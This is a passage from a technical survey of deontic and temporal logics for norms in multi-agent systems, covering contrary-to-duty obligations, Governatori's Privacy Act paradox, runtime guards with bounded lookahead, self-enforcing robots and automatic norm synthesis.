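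Neufeld and colleagues saw the same problem in a simple game. A merchant had to avoid dangerous areas, and if it entered one, it had to hand its goods to the bandits there. It could not reach the market without entering a dangerous area. Under full compliance the merchant could not leave its home area, and under weak compliance its best route went through both dangerous areas. A designer who keeps the two violation formulas separate and ranks them can specify the intended behaviour, which is to avoid danger where possible and give up the goods otherwise.

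Timing resolves some of these puzzles. If the agent pays without approval at step 4 and has until step 6 to recover the money, the breach and the new duty concern different steps. But *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) notes that timing cannot resolve every case, and mentions a puzzle about dogs and warning signs. In the usual version, there ought to be no dog, and without a dog there ought to be no warning sign, but if there is a dog there ought to be a sign. Timing does not help here because the dog and the sign are present at the same time, just as the killing and its gentleness are.

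### The Privacy Act paradox

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, revised in 2015, presents the most direct argument against using LTL for norms. He invents a Privacy Act, based on Australian privacy principles, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information unless a court order authorises it.
2. If someone collects personal information illegally, destroying it before accessing it is a defence.
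3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they may also collect personal information.

The Act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap. Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both at once, then realises it had no right to the personal information and destroys it unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal information. But the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so section 3 still prohibited it from collecting medical information.

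Governatori put this case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, law professors and corporate lawyers. All of them said without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. He calls this a "pseudo empirical validation", since only a court or a similar authority could settle the question. The dispute is about whether LTL can reproduce the verdict, not about the verdict itself.

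Let $A$ mean that the organisation collects personal information, $B$ that it destroys this information unread, $C$ that a court order is in force, and $D$ that the organisation collects medical information. Governatori's argument then goes as follows:

- A prohibition applies throughout a period, so "must not collect" becomes $\mathsf{G}\neg A$.
- Deontic logic usually defines permission as the absence of a prohibition. The negation of $\mathsf{G}\neg A$ is $\mathsf{F}A$, so "may collect" becomes "eventually collects".
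- Permissions override prohibitions here, so the prohibition on $A$ applies only when $C$ is false.
- Repair needs a new operator. The obvious condition for a repair duty, $\mathsf{G}\neg A \wedge A$, can never be true, since it requires the organisation both never to collect and to collect now. Governatori therefore defines $\varphi \otimes \psi$ to be true if $\varphi$ always holds, or if $\varphi$ fails at some step and $\psi$ holds at that step or later.
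- A system complies if it satisfies all the formulas that represent the norms.

The Act becomes four formulas. (Governatori calls them N1 to N4, but they have nothing to do with the purchasing rules.)

$$\begin{aligned}
(1)\quad & \neg C \rightarrow (\neg A \otimes B) \\
(2)\quad & C \rightarrow \mathsf{F}A \\
(3)\quad & \mathsf{G}\neg A \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\neg D \\
(4)\quad & \mathsf{F}A \rightarrow \mathsf{F}D
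\end{aligned}$$

In the disputed history, $A$ and $D$ happen at step 1, $B$ happens at step 2, and there is never a court order. Formula (1) is true at step 1 because the destruction follows the collection, and (2) is true because there is no order. Formula (3) is true because the organisation collects personal information, which makes the condition $\mathsf{G}\neg A$ false. Formula (4) is true because the organisation collects both kinds. All four also hold at every later step. The history is therefore compliant under the formulas, although the lawyers called it illegal.

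The error comes from formula (3). In Section 3, the prohibition on collecting medical information depends on whether the organisation *may* collect personal information, but in the formula it depends on whether the organisation ever *does*. Under the formula, the organisation can therefore escape the prohibition by collecting personal information illegally.

Governatori concedes that his example defeats only one formalisation and does not show that LTL cannot represent the Act, but he defends his translation as the natural one. If a prohibition is $\mathsf{G}\neg A$ and permission is the absence of prohibition, permission has to be $\mathsf{F}A$. A designer who rejects this needs another way to express permission, because under the Act permissions can determine which prohibitions apply.

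Governatori also argues that the problem extends beyond LTL. Many logics count an act as permitted if it occurs in at least one legally acceptable state. But a state in which someone has made up for a violation is also acceptable, though not ideal, so these logics may count the violation itself as permitted. He reports that the paradox arises in standard deontic logic and conjectures that similar paradoxes arise in other logics of this kind.

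### The reply in LTL

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) reply in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that "permitted" and "will eventually happen" mean different things. They sort runs into three classes rather than translating the Act section by section. The classes are shown here, with the first formula slightly simplified.

| Class | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | $\mathsf{G}(C \vee (\neg A \wedge \neg D))$ |
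| Weakly compliant | $\mathsf{F}(\neg C \wedge A) \wedge \mathsf{G}((\neg C \wedge A) \rightarrow \mathsf{F}B) \wedge \mathsf{G}(\neg C \rightarrow \neg D)$ |
| Violating | $\mathsf{F}(\neg C \wedge (D \vee (A \wedge \neg\mathsf{F}B)))$ |

Every run belongs to exactly one class. The disputed history is violating because $D$ occurs without $C$.

Governatori had anticipated a reply of this kind. He agreed that someone could work out which paths breach the norms and then write formulas to match, but called this "*ex post*" analysis useless for two reasons. People would have to do the legal reasoning before the logic could help, and checking a system against formulas derived from its own lawful paths would always succeed. The first reason applies to the formulas of Alechina and colleagues, but the second does not, because they derived the formulas from the Act and a system can fail to satisfy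 them, as the disputed history does.

Neufeld and colleagues find each side partly right. They prove that no LTL formula can behave like the statement "this is obligatory". If one did, it would be true of exactly the runs that comply with the obligation, and its negation would represent the absence of the obligation, which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so every run would satisfy the negation. A run that complied with the obligation would then satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible. But the proof doesn't rule out formulas that describe which runs comply, and Alechina and colleagues claim to provide only those.

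A monitor could not use Alechina and colleagues' classification as it stands, because $\mathsf{F}B$ sets no deadline for $B$. They acknowledge that a real law would set a time limit.

### A past-time version

The past-time version below is original working and comes from neither paper. It treats permission as a recorded fact, so $C$ is true at every step at which a court order is in force. Three formulas are then enough for the Act:

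- $A \wedge \neg C$: the organisation illegally collects personal information.
- $\neg B \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} (A \wedge \neg C)$: it has done so and has not yet repaired the breach.
- $D \wedge \neg C$: it illegally collects medical information.

In the disputed history, all three formulas are true at step 1. At step 2 the organisation destroys the personal information, so the second formula becomes false. Nothing repairs the medical breach, and $\mathsf{P}(D \wedge \neg C)$ remains true for the rest of the history. These results match the lawyers' verdict.

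Other histories show that Governatori's formulas are also too strict in places.

| History | Verdict under the Act | Governatori's formulas | Past-time formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order, both kinds collected, personal data destroyed unread | Illegal | **All true** | Medical breach |
| No order, personal data collected and destroyed unread | Excused | **(4) is false** | Breach, repaired |
| Order always in force, nothing collected | Legal | **(2) is false** | No breach |
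| No order, only medical data collected | Illegal | (3) is false | Medical breach |
| No order, personal data collected and kept | Illegal | (1) and (4) are false | Breach, not repaired |

Bold type marks the wrong verdicts. In the second and third rows, the formulas turn a permission into a duty. Under these formulas, an organisation with a court order must use it, and one that collects personal information must also collect medical information.

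The past-time version needs an atom *read* in the log, because the defence in section 2 works only if nobody has accessed the data. The formula $\textit{read} \wedge (\neg B \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} (A \wedge \neg C))$ is true at the step where the organisation loses its defence, and destroying the data afterwards cannot restore that defence. Each set of data also needs its own identifier. Otherwise, one destruction clears every earlier illegal collection, just as one receipt cleared two payments. If the organisation collects and destroys data in the same step, the breach is unrepaired under the "since" formula but repaired under Governatori's operator. Replacing $A \wedge \neg C$ with $A \wedge \neg C \wedge \neg B$ removes that difference.

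None of this answers Governatori's complaint about the legal reasoning. To arrive at $D \wedge \neg C$, someone had to read section 3, look in section 1 for the conditions under which an organisation may collect personal information, and decide that the defence in section 2 does not amount to permission, all without help from the logic.

This becomes a practical problem when the law is amended. Suppose parliament changes section 1 to allow collection with the person's consent, $K$. The formula for personal information becomes $A \wedge \neg C \wedge \neg K$. The formula for medical information must also change, although nobody has amended section 3. A designer can reduce the risk of missing the second change by defining $\textit{may}_A$ once, as $C$, and writing the two violations as $A \wedge \neg\textit{may}_A$ and $D \wedge \neg\textit{may}_A$. The amendment then changes only the definition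 of $\textit{may}_A$. Somebody still has to find every exception and decide which rule prevails, which is easy with three sections but much harder with a long statute full of cross-references.

### Leaving exceptions to a theorem prover

Defeasible deontic logic can do some of this reasoning automatically. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes its three kinds of rule. The conclusion of a strict rule always follows from its conditions. The conclusion of a defeasible rule follows unless there is evidence against it. A defeater can only block a conclusion. A designer can also state which of two conflicting rules prevails. In such a logic, the first and third sections of the Privacy Act could become four defeasible rules:

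- r1: nobody may collect personal information.
- r2: someone with a court order may collect personal information (prevails over r1).
- r3: nobody may collect medical information.
- r4: anyone who may collect personal information may collect medical information (prevails over r3).

In the disputed case there is no court order, so r2 gives no permission. Rule r4 therefore gives none either, and r3 applies, whether or not the organisation actually collected personal information. If parliament adds consent as a ground for collection, the designer adds one rule, and the effect on medical information follows automatically. The designer still has to rank the rules, but a theorem prover works out the consequences in time proportional to the size of the rule set.

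The drawback is that the basic logic has no temporal operators, though a monitor could supply the missing history by passing the current values of its past-time formulas to the prover as facts. Neufeld and colleagues also note that an agent that consults a prover before every action runs more slowly and cannot plan ahead to avoid trouble.

They therefore run the prover before the agent starts. Their algorithm uses the prover to check whether each combination of atoms leaves an obligation unmet, and writes an LTL formula that forbids each bad combination. This automates the reasoning that Governatori expected people to do by hand. The algorithm takes time exponential in the number of atoms, but has to run only once.

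The printed formula for bad combinations is flawed because it lists only the atoms that are true. The formula for collecting personal information without an order would therefore be $\mathsf{G}\neg A$, which also forbids collection with an order. Listing the false atoms as well would correct this. The method also enforces only full compliance, so contrary-to-duty obligations have no effect on the result.

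*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) handles contrary-to-duty obligations by requiring every obligation it derives to be consistent with the known facts. In its example, a manager ought to review a budget and then submit it for approval, but ought not to submit it if she has not reviewed it. If she does not review it, only the duty not to submit it is consistent with the facts. This avoids a contradiction, but the logic seems to drop the duty she has broken, which a record of violations must include.

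### Ranking a norm above its repair

Governatori and Rotolo introduced the $\otimes$ operator in 2006. In their logic, $A \otimes B$ means that $A$ is obligatory and that $B$ repairs a violation of $A$. Chains can be longer, so the purchasing agent could have "make no unauthorised payment $\otimes$ recover the money $\otimes$ report the loss". The order matters because complying with the first duty is better than complying with the second. If one rule makes $A$ obligatory and another makes $B$ obligatory when $A$ fails, the logic can merge them into $A \otimes B$.

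This keeps the distinction between full compliance and second-best compliance, which a single LTL formula loses. The operator also shows when a repair makes a norm empty. For example, $A \otimes \neg A$ is always satisfied, because breaking the duty $A$ counts as repairing it.

The 2006 version of Governatori and Rotolo's logic has no deadlines, and they admit that the negation of a chain is hard to interpret intuitively. *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) showed that a substantial fragment of the logic translates into classical modal logic.

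Under this operator, fulfilling the second duty also counts as making up for breaking the first. That is true of destroying the data under the Privacy Act, but killing someone gently doesn't make up for killing them. Governatori himself accepts that a violation can create a duty that doesn't compensate for it.

A related problem arises when the broken duty and the repair duty both remain in force. Someone who breaks a promise ought to apologise, but also ought to have kept the promise. In a logic that joins the two duties, it follows that the person ought to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. Governatori and Rotolo's *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity* avoids this conclusion by joining obligations only when none of them depends on the violation of another. Violation formulas avoid it too, because they never yield obligations, but this also means that an agent cannot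 use them to work out what it ought to do after a breach.

### Obligations that repeat until a deadline

In *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) combine obligation, time and exceptions in one logic, which extends a temporal version of answer set programming. They presented it at AAMAS 2025 under the name DeoTEL.

DeoTEL allows an act to be both obligatory and forbidden at the same step, provided that the facts show whether the agent performed it. In the gentle murder example, if the agent kills at the second step, the logic derives duties to kill gently and to kill at that step, alongside the prohibition on killing. The conflict is allowed because the agent has already violated the prohibition. At every other step, only the prohibition applies.

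For duties that last over time, DeoTEL uses *repeaters*. A repeater is an extra atom that renews an obligation at each step until a deadline arrives or another rule cancels it. One of Soldà and colleagues' examples has these rules:

- After a positive test, stay in quarantine until a negative test.
- After a positive test while in quarantine, report the quarantine before a negative test.
- While breaking quarantine, do not report being in quarantine.
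- After breaking quarantine, pay a fine by the end of the month.

Suppose someone tests positive while in quarantine, leaves without reporting it, and then tests negative. At that step the second rule requires a report and the third forbids one, so the person violates one either way. DeoTEL accepts such a dilemma once the record shows whether the person reported. It can also cancel the quarantine duty when a lockdown ends, or suspend it in an emergency.

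A repeater stores a summary of the past, much like the bit that a monitor stores for "since". If no step has both a positive and a negative test, a past-time violation formula for the first rule is

$$\neg\textit{quarantine} \wedge \big(\textit{positive} \vee \mathsf{Y}(\neg\textit{negative} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{positive})\big)$$

This formula detects the same breaches as the repeater. DeoTEL can also derive the obligation itself, so other rules can refer to it, cancel it or make exceptions to it.

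Soldà and colleagues' benchmarks are worked examples from the literature on normative reasoning. They show that DeoTEL can represent repair, cancellation, exceptions and dilemmas, but include no running times. Deciding whether a set of DeoTEL rules has a model is EXPSPACE-complete. For a fragment that covers all the paper's examples, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL, and there is a compact translation into LTL. The paper deals with a single agent and leaves implementation to future work.

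### Linking norms to sanctions

If a norm sets a fine for each offence, the system has to tell offences apart. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, do this for social simulations, where simulated agents react to each other's behaviour. Their logic has a single fixed past and a branching future. It labels each violation with the norm, the agent and the time. A violation stays on record permanently, and a repair or punishment only adds to the record.

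The main example is a plaza where littering is forbidden. An agent that drops litter must pick it up before leaving or pay a fine. Each can it drops is a separate violation. The logic compares the number of repairs with the number of unrepaired violations, so an agent that drops three cans can't make up for all of them by picking up one. Another norm requires an agent that sees someone littering to call out the offender, and a further norm requires others to call out a bystander who keeps quiet.

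The logic handles overlapping deadlines less well. Under its definition of obligation, a tenant does not owe June's rent until they have paid May's or missed the deadline for it. Mellema and Dignum also describe as preliminary their treatment of which actions cause a violation. They do not know how hard it is to reason in their logic, or whether any algorithm can decide the validity of every formula.

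*Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) adds obligations to the situation calculus, a logic of actions and their effects, as a step towards formalising legal contracts. It leaves violations and contrary-to-duty obligations to future work.

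## Preventing violations before they happen

A monitor reports an unauthorised payment after the money has left the account. If the loss would be serious, the company will want a program that blocks the payment instead. Blocking is harder because the program has to determine before each step which actions to allow, and a step that breaks no rule now can still make a later breach unavoidable.

In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina and colleagues study this problem for norms written as LTL formulas. The norms use only future operators and are evaluated once, from the first state of a run. The formulas that enforce them may also contain past operators, because they apply partway through a run.

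### Guards and what they must achieve

A guard is a function $G$ that takes the history so far and returns the set of states that may come next. It disables transitions while the system runs, without removing them from the model of the system, so it can allow a transition after one history and block it after another.

A guard that blocks everything would prevent every violation, so Alechina and colleagues define several further properties:

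- A guard is *deadlock-free* if it always leaves at least one next state, after every history that it has itself allowed.
- A deadlock-free guard *enforces* a norm $\varphi$ if every run it allows satisfies $\varphi$.
- It enforces $\varphi$ *perfectly* if it also allows every run of the system that satisfies $\varphi$.
- It enforces $\varphi$ *optimally* if no other deadlock-free guard enforces $\varphi$ and allows all the same runs and more.

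(If no run of the system satisfies the norm, the definition counts the norm as enforced anyway.)

A simple guard for N1 checks before each step whether $\textit{pay} \rightarrow (\neg\textit{revoke} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{approve})$ would be true at the proposed next state, and blocks that state if not. In the example history, it would have stopped the payment at step 4. The guard is deadlock-free as long as the agent can always do something other than pay. It enforces N1 perfectly if no run starts with an unauthorised payment, because a guard has no control over the first state. Action masks for learning agents work in a similar way.

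This guard needs to check only one step at a time because an agent that has obeyed N1 so far can always continue to obey it. Other norms require checking further ahead.

### The canonical guard

Alechina and colleagues show how to derive a guard directly from any norm. The *canonical guard* of $\varphi$ uses the formula

$$\gamma_\varphi = \mathsf{P}(\mathsf{Y}\bot \wedge \varphi)$$

They intend $\mathsf{Y}\bot$ to mark the first state, so the formula means "$\varphi$ held at the first state". As explained earlier, the marker that works under their definition of "yesterday" is $\neg\mathsf{Y}\top$. Since $\varphi$ is about the future, its truth at the first state can depend on steps that have not happened yet. The canonical guard therefore allows a next state $s$ if the model contains at least one run that begins with the history so far, continues to $s$ and satisfies $\varphi$. It blocks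 $s$ exactly when moving there would complete a bad prefix, counting only the continuations that this system can produce.

If the canonical guard is deadlock-free and enforces the norm, it does so optimally. If it does not enforce the norm, no guard can enforce it perfectly. The canonical guard never blocks a step that belongs to some compliant run. If it allows a violating run, every finite prefix of that run is also a prefix of some compliant run. A perfect guard would have to allow all of these prefixes, and therefore the violating run too.

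So far the guard has unlimited lookahead. With a lookahead of $W$, it can examine only the history and the next $W$ states, which together form a *view*. It evaluates the guard formula on a view as if the view were the whole run, and allows a next state if the formula is true on at least one possible view that passes through that state. "Eventually $p$" is then true only if $p$ occurs somewhere in the view. "Always $p$" is true if $p$ holds throughout the view, even if $p$ fails one step later.

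### A norm that needs a lookahead of three

One of the paper's two main examples is a system with six states. From $s_0$ there are two paths:

$$s_0 \rightarrow s_1 \rightarrow s_2 \rightarrow s_3 \rightarrow s_3 \rightarrow \cdots \qquad\qquad s_0 \rightarrow s_4 \rightarrow s_5 \rightarrow s_5 \rightarrow \cdots$$

The atom $p$ is true everywhere except at $s_3$, and the norm is $\mathsf{G}p$, "always $p$". The only compliant run goes through $s_4$.

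The purchasing agent's problem has the same structure. At $s_0$ the agent has an invoice from a supplier that the company has already struck off. It can pay ($s_1$), after which a receipt is due that it may not file ($s_2$), and then the books close without one ($s_3$). Or it can decline to pay ($s_4$) and carry on with other work ($s_5$). Here $p$ means that no norm has been broken.

| Lookahead | Views from $s_0$ | Is $s_1$ allowed? | Result |
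|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s_0 s_1$ and $s_0 s_4$ | yes | Deadlock possible at $s_2$ |
| 2 | $s_0 s_1 s_2$ and $s_0 s_4 s_5$ | yes | Deadlock possible at $s_1$ |
| 3 | $s_0 s_1 s_2 s_3$ and $s_0 s_4 s_5 s_5$ | no | Perfect enforcement |

With a lookahead of 2, the guard allows the payment because $p$ holds at all three states of the view. One step later, the only view is $s_0 s_1 s_2 s_3$, which contains a violation, so the guard has no state left to allow. With a lookahead of 3, the guard detects the violation while the agent still has a choice.

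A longer path to the violation would require a longer lookahead. If each step lasted a day and the books closed thirty days after the payment, the guard would have to look about thirty steps ahead. If three things could happen each day, there would be $3^{30}$ possible paths, or about 200 trillion.

### A norm that guards can enforce only imperfectly

The other example has two states. In $s_0$ the atom $p$ is false, and the agent can stay there or move to $s_1$. In $s_1$ $p$ is true, and the agent stays there forever. The norm is $\mathsf{F}p$, "eventually $p$". State $s_0$ could mean that a receipt is outstanding, and $s_1$ that the agent has filed it.

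A guard that always requires $s_1$ next enforces this norm, but not perfectly, because it forbids the agent to wait even one extra step before filing. No guard can enforce it perfectly. A perfect guard would have to allow every finite delay, so it could never block a further delay, and the agent could delay forever. No guard is optimal here either, because any guard that enforces the norm must require the receipt at some point, and another guard could require it one step later.

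The canonical guard with a lookahead of 1 gives the same result as requiring $s_1$. It blocks the view $s_0 s_0$ because that view does not contain $p$, and it allows the view $s_0 s_1$ because that one does.

Increasing the lookahead to 2 makes the guard useless. The paper does not work through this case, so the calculation here is original. Suppose the agent has spent $n$ steps in $s_0$ and proposes to stay for one more. The guard can now see two steps ahead, and one possible view is

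$$\underbrace{s_0 \cdots s_0}_{n}\; s_0\; s_1$$

This view contains $p$, so the guard allows the delay. The same is true for every $n$, so the agent can stay in $s_0$ forever. The guard never requires the agent to file the receipt at the current step, because the agent could still file it at the next one.

This conflicts with the paper's advice on choosing a lookahead. Alechina and colleagues state that the canonical guard enforces a liveness norm if the lookahead equals the largest number of transitions needed to satisfy the norm from any initial state. In this system that number is 1, and a lookahead of 1 works. They also give an upper bound on the number and say that a designer may use it instead of calculating the exact value. For $\mathsf{F}p$ the bound is the number of states in the model, which is 2 here, and a lookahead of 2 fails.

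Even the exact value can fail. For example, suppose an agent can move through the states $a \rightarrow b \rightarrow c$ or stay in any of them, and $p$ is true only at $c$. From $a$, the agent needs two transitions to satisfy $\mathsf{F}p$.

| Lookahead | At $a$ | At $b$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No state allowed | – | Deadlock |
| 2 | Must move to $b$ | May stay | The agent can stay at $b$ forever |
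| 3 or more | May stay | May stay | The agent can stay at $a$ forever |

The canonical guard cannot enforce the norm in this system, however far it looks ahead, so the paper's proposition about liveness norms appears to be false as stated. The guard fails because its window moves forward with the agent. A designer can avoid this by setting a fixed deadline, such as "$p$ within five steps of the start", and blocking any step after which the agent could no longer meet it. Alternatively, the guard can store each state's distance from $p$ and require every step to reduce that distance until $p$ is true. Both guards forbid some runs that satisfy $\mathsf{F}p$, as every guard for this norm must. The fixed deadline replaces the liveness norm with a safety norm, as N2 does by requiring the receipt before the books close.

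### Computing guards in advance

Testing an arbitrary guard takes a lot of computation. The table shows the main results of Alechina and colleagues. Problems in 2EXPTIME can take time up to $2^{2^n}$, where $n$ is polynomial in the size of the input.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is a guard deadlock-free, if its formula can mix past and future operators? | In 2EXPTIME |
| The same, if its formula has one past operator and no future ones? | In PSPACE |
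| The same, if its formula has no temporal operators? | Polynomial time |
| Does a deadlock-free guard enforce a given norm? | PSPACE-hard, in 2EXPTIME |

The second bound is higher than necessary. A guard with one past operator needs only one stored bit, so a program can pair each state of the model with each value of the bit and search in polynomial time for a reachable pair from which the guard allows nothing.

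Alechina and colleagues prove that for each safety norm built with "always" and "next" and without "until", a program can compute a lookahead with which the canonical guard enforces the norm perfectly, so the guard needs no testing. For $\mathsf{G}p$ in a model with $|S|$ states, a lookahead of $|S|$ is enough. If $p$ is false somewhere, fewer than $|S|$ states satisfy it, so a path of $|S|$ states that all satisfy $p$ must visit one of them twice. The agent can then repeat that cycle forever. In the six-state example this bound is 6, although 3 is enough. The result assumes that each initial state has at least one compliant run. State $s_1$ has none, so no guard could help if the system started there.

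If every state has a transition to itself, a lookahead of 1 is enough for $\mathsf{G}p$, because the agent can always avoid a violation by staying in its current state. But in many systems doing nothing is not safe, as when an agent breaks N2 by doing nothing while the books close.

For norms of the form $\mathsf{G}\psi$, where $\psi$ looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, the guard can use a list of forbidden states instead of looking ahead. The list starts with the states that violate the norm. The program then adds every state whose successors are all on the list, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the six-state example, the list grows as follows:

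1. $s_3$ violates the norm.
2. The only successor of $s_2$ is $s_3$, so $s_2$ goes on the list.
3. The only successor of $s_1$ is $s_2$, so $s_1$ goes on the list.
4. $s_0$ also leads to $s_4$, so it stays off, and the list is complete.

While the system runs, the guard only has to check whether the next state is on the list. This enforces the norm perfectly with a lookahead of 1, and the list takes polynomial time to compute.

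N1 does not fit this pattern directly, because its future-time version contains "weak until". It fits if the state includes an atom *approved*, as in $\mathsf{G}(\textit{pay} \rightarrow \textit{approved})$. The list then contains the states in which the agent pays without approval.

All these methods require a complete, finite model of everything the agents can do together, and a guard that observes every past event. "Polynomial time" means polynomial in the size of that model, and twenty small agents can have $10^{20}$ joint states. In an open system there may be no reliable model. N1 is less affected, since its guard needs only the history, the proposed step and the fact that the agent can always refrain from paying. The guard against paying a struck-off supplier depends much more on the model, and would allow the payment if the model wrongly included a way out of $s_2$.

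### Agents that enforce norms on themselves

A guard belongs to the organisation that runs the system. An agent can also restrict its own behaviour, which is useful if it moves between organisations whose rules its designer did not know. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes a rescue robot that normally searches a building room by room. It joins a team whose norm requires a robot to tell the others that it has surveyed a room before it goes to another. The next team may have a different norm, so it is better not to build this one into the robot.

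Their method adds a layer on top of the robot's existing program. It first translates each norm into small rules about the current and next step. For the rescue norm, these are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\textit{surveyed} &\rightarrow \neg\textit{leave} & \qquad \textit{surveyed} &\rightarrow (w \vee \textit{notify}) \\
w &\rightarrow \mathsf{X}\neg\textit{leave} & \qquad w &\rightarrow \mathsf{X}(w \vee \textit{notify})
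\end{aligned}$$

The extra atom $w$ means the robot still has to notify the others. It works much like the bit a monitor stores for $\neg\textit{notify} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{surveyed}$. At each step, the layer allows an action the robot's program chooses if the rules permit it. The layer can also trigger an action that the rules require but the program would not have chosen, such as sending the message.

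The formula is stricter than the norm it represents because it applies again at every step the robot spends in a surveyed room. If the robot notifies the others and then does anything else before leaving, it has to notify them again. The past-time rule $\textit{leave} \rightarrow \mathsf{P}\,\textit{notify}$, with separate atoms for each room, avoids this because it only requires that the robot has sent a notification.

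The agent in this 2013 design halts if every available action would break a norm. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that all its behaviour up to that point complies, which they call weak compliance. They acknowledge that an agent that never did anything would also comply weakly. (This is a third meaning of the term, different from the one used by Barth and colleagues and the one used by Neufeld and colleagues.)

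The later paper *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) shows why halting is not good enough. A care robot must leave a patient's room as soon as the family enters, and must hold a device as soon as the doctor asks. If both happen together and the robot halts, it complies weakly but fails both the family and the doctor. The paper therefore defines strong compliance, which requires every step of an infinite run to satisfy the norms, so the agent cannot comply by halting. It may still perform a "wait" action if the norms allow it.

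They prove that an agent complies strongly exactly when it never reaches a state of conflict. In such a state, every way of satisfying the norms would require an action the agent is unable to perform, an action that another norm forbids, or two actions at once. Some kinds of norm never lead to conflict, whatever program the agent runs:

- norms that only forbid particular actions at the next step, because the agent can always wait
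- norms that require an action at the next step, if the agent is always able to perform it when the norm applies and no two such norms apply together
- norms of the form "do $a$ before $b$", like the rescue norm.

A robot can easily satisfy this guarantee without doing anything useful. If it waits forever, it never leaves the room without notifying the others, so it complies with the last kind of norm. The rule language cannot forbid this because it cannot require that something eventually happen.

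Van Riemsdijk and colleagues gave their agents no lookahead, to keep the computation at each step small. The agent needs only its current state, its norms and knowledge of its own actions. As a result, it can get into a conflict that a guard with a model of the system would have avoided, as the purchasing agent does when it pays a struck-off supplier. The method also assumes that the agent has already decided to follow the norms, and a merchant who gains from overcharging has no reason to use it.

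### Synthesising norms from a goal

The discussion so far has assumed that someone has already written the norm. Shoham and Tennenholtz devised their social laws by hand, but a program can also search for a norm that achieves a stated goal. *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, does this for norms that depend on the history, such as a ban on starting an experiment before the ethics committee has approved it.

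They represent such a norm as a Mealy machine, an automaton that produces an output as it reads its input. At each step, the machine reads the system's state and outputs a list of actions that particular agents may not perform next. For N1 it needs two internal states, "approval in force" and "no approval in force", and it forbids payment in the second. Such machines can also impose rules that past-time formulas cannot express, such as a ban on every second payment.

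The machine issues its list before the agents act in the coming step. If the manager revokes an approval at the same moment as the agent pays, N1 is broken even though the machine allowed the payment. A guard in the 2015 model can avoid this because it checks the combined result of everyone's actions.

The designer states the goal in ATL\*, a logic for describing what groups of agents can achieve. The formula $\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle \varphi$ means that the agents in $A$ have a strategy that makes $\varphi$ true whatever the others do. One goal in the paper is to prevent a group of juvenile delinquents from being able to organise a road race. A ban on fast driving would achieve this, but it would also stop ambulances from driving fast. If the designer adds a goal for the ambulances, the norm has to restrict only the delinquents.

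To find a norm, the method adds to the system an extra player whose moves are lists of forbidden actions. A suitable norm exists exactly when this player has a strategy that achieves the goal, and the program can convert that strategy into a machine. The method needs a full model of what the agents' actions do, but no information about their preferences.

In the paper's main example, agent 1 can only wait, and agent 2 can either wait or ask agent 1 for work. After each piece of work, agent 1 should have two consecutive steps of rest. The printed solution has three internal states and starts forbidding requests one step too late, so agent 2 can ask again immediately after the first request. A shorter past-time rule fixes this by forbidding agent 2 from asking while $\textit{work} \vee \mathsf{Y}\,\textit{work}$ is true.

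The synthesis method of Alechina and colleagues takes double exponential time when the goal is for some agents to be *able* to do something, and generally triple exponential time when the goal is for some agents to be *unable* to do something. They also consider removing existing norms to achieve a new goal. With $k$ norms in force, their method tests all $2^k$ combinations.

### Norms that restrict agents no more than necessary

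A synthesised norm may achieve its goal but forbid far more than necessary. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (2025) therefore assigns each prohibition a cost, which can represent the expense of enforcing it or the inconvenience to the agents. It also adds a "do nothing" action that no norm may forbid.

Its example is a crossroads where one vehicle travels north–south and another travels east–west, and they crash if both go at once. The goal is for the first vehicle to have a strategy for crossing repeatedly without a crash. A norm that stops each vehicle in turn, like a traffic light, achieves this.

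Suppose the first vehicle is an ambulance, so stopping it costs 100 and stopping the other vehicle costs 1. The traffic light then costs 100 at every second step. A norm that permanently stops the second vehicle never costs more than 1 and still achieves the goal, which mentions only the ambulance. A designer who wants the second vehicle to cross too has to include that in the goal.

Capping the cost of each step does not make synthesis harder in the worst case. But when the aim is to minimise the average cost over an infinite run, sometimes no finite machine achieves the minimum. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* describes a system in which $p$ must keep happening forever. For every $n$, a norm with $n$ internal states achieves this at an average cost of $1/n$, so a larger machine can always lower the cost, but no finite machine reaches zero. Similarly, in the two-state receipt example,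 a guard can always allow one more step of delay but cannot allow delay forever. For simple goals, however, there is always a norm whose average cost is within any chosen margin of the lowest possible.

### Enforcers that can also cause events

Alechina and colleagues' guards can disable any transition in the model, so a guard could enforce N2 there by keeping the books open until the agent has filed its receipt. In a real company, the closing date may depend on tax law, and the guard may have no control over it.

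Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2022), in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, therefore specify which events an enforcer can *suppress*, meaning stop from happening, and which it can *cause*. Whether it can enforce a policy depends on these powers. The policies use the same kind of logic as Basin and colleagues' monitors, with variables and time limits.

The purchasing rules show the difference:

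| Rule | A power that is enough to enforce it |
|---|---|
| N1: no payment without an approval in force | Suppressing payments |
| N2: file a receipt before the books close | Suppressing the closing, or causing a receipt |
| File each receipt within seven days | Causing a receipt when the time runs out |

An enforcer that could only suppress payments could still satisfy all three rules by blocking every payment, but then the company would never pay anyone.

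For a broad class of safety policies, Hublet and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable if and only if it is equivalent to one in a simpler part of the language. They define this part by the form of its formulas, so a designer who writes a policy in that form knows that it is enforceable.

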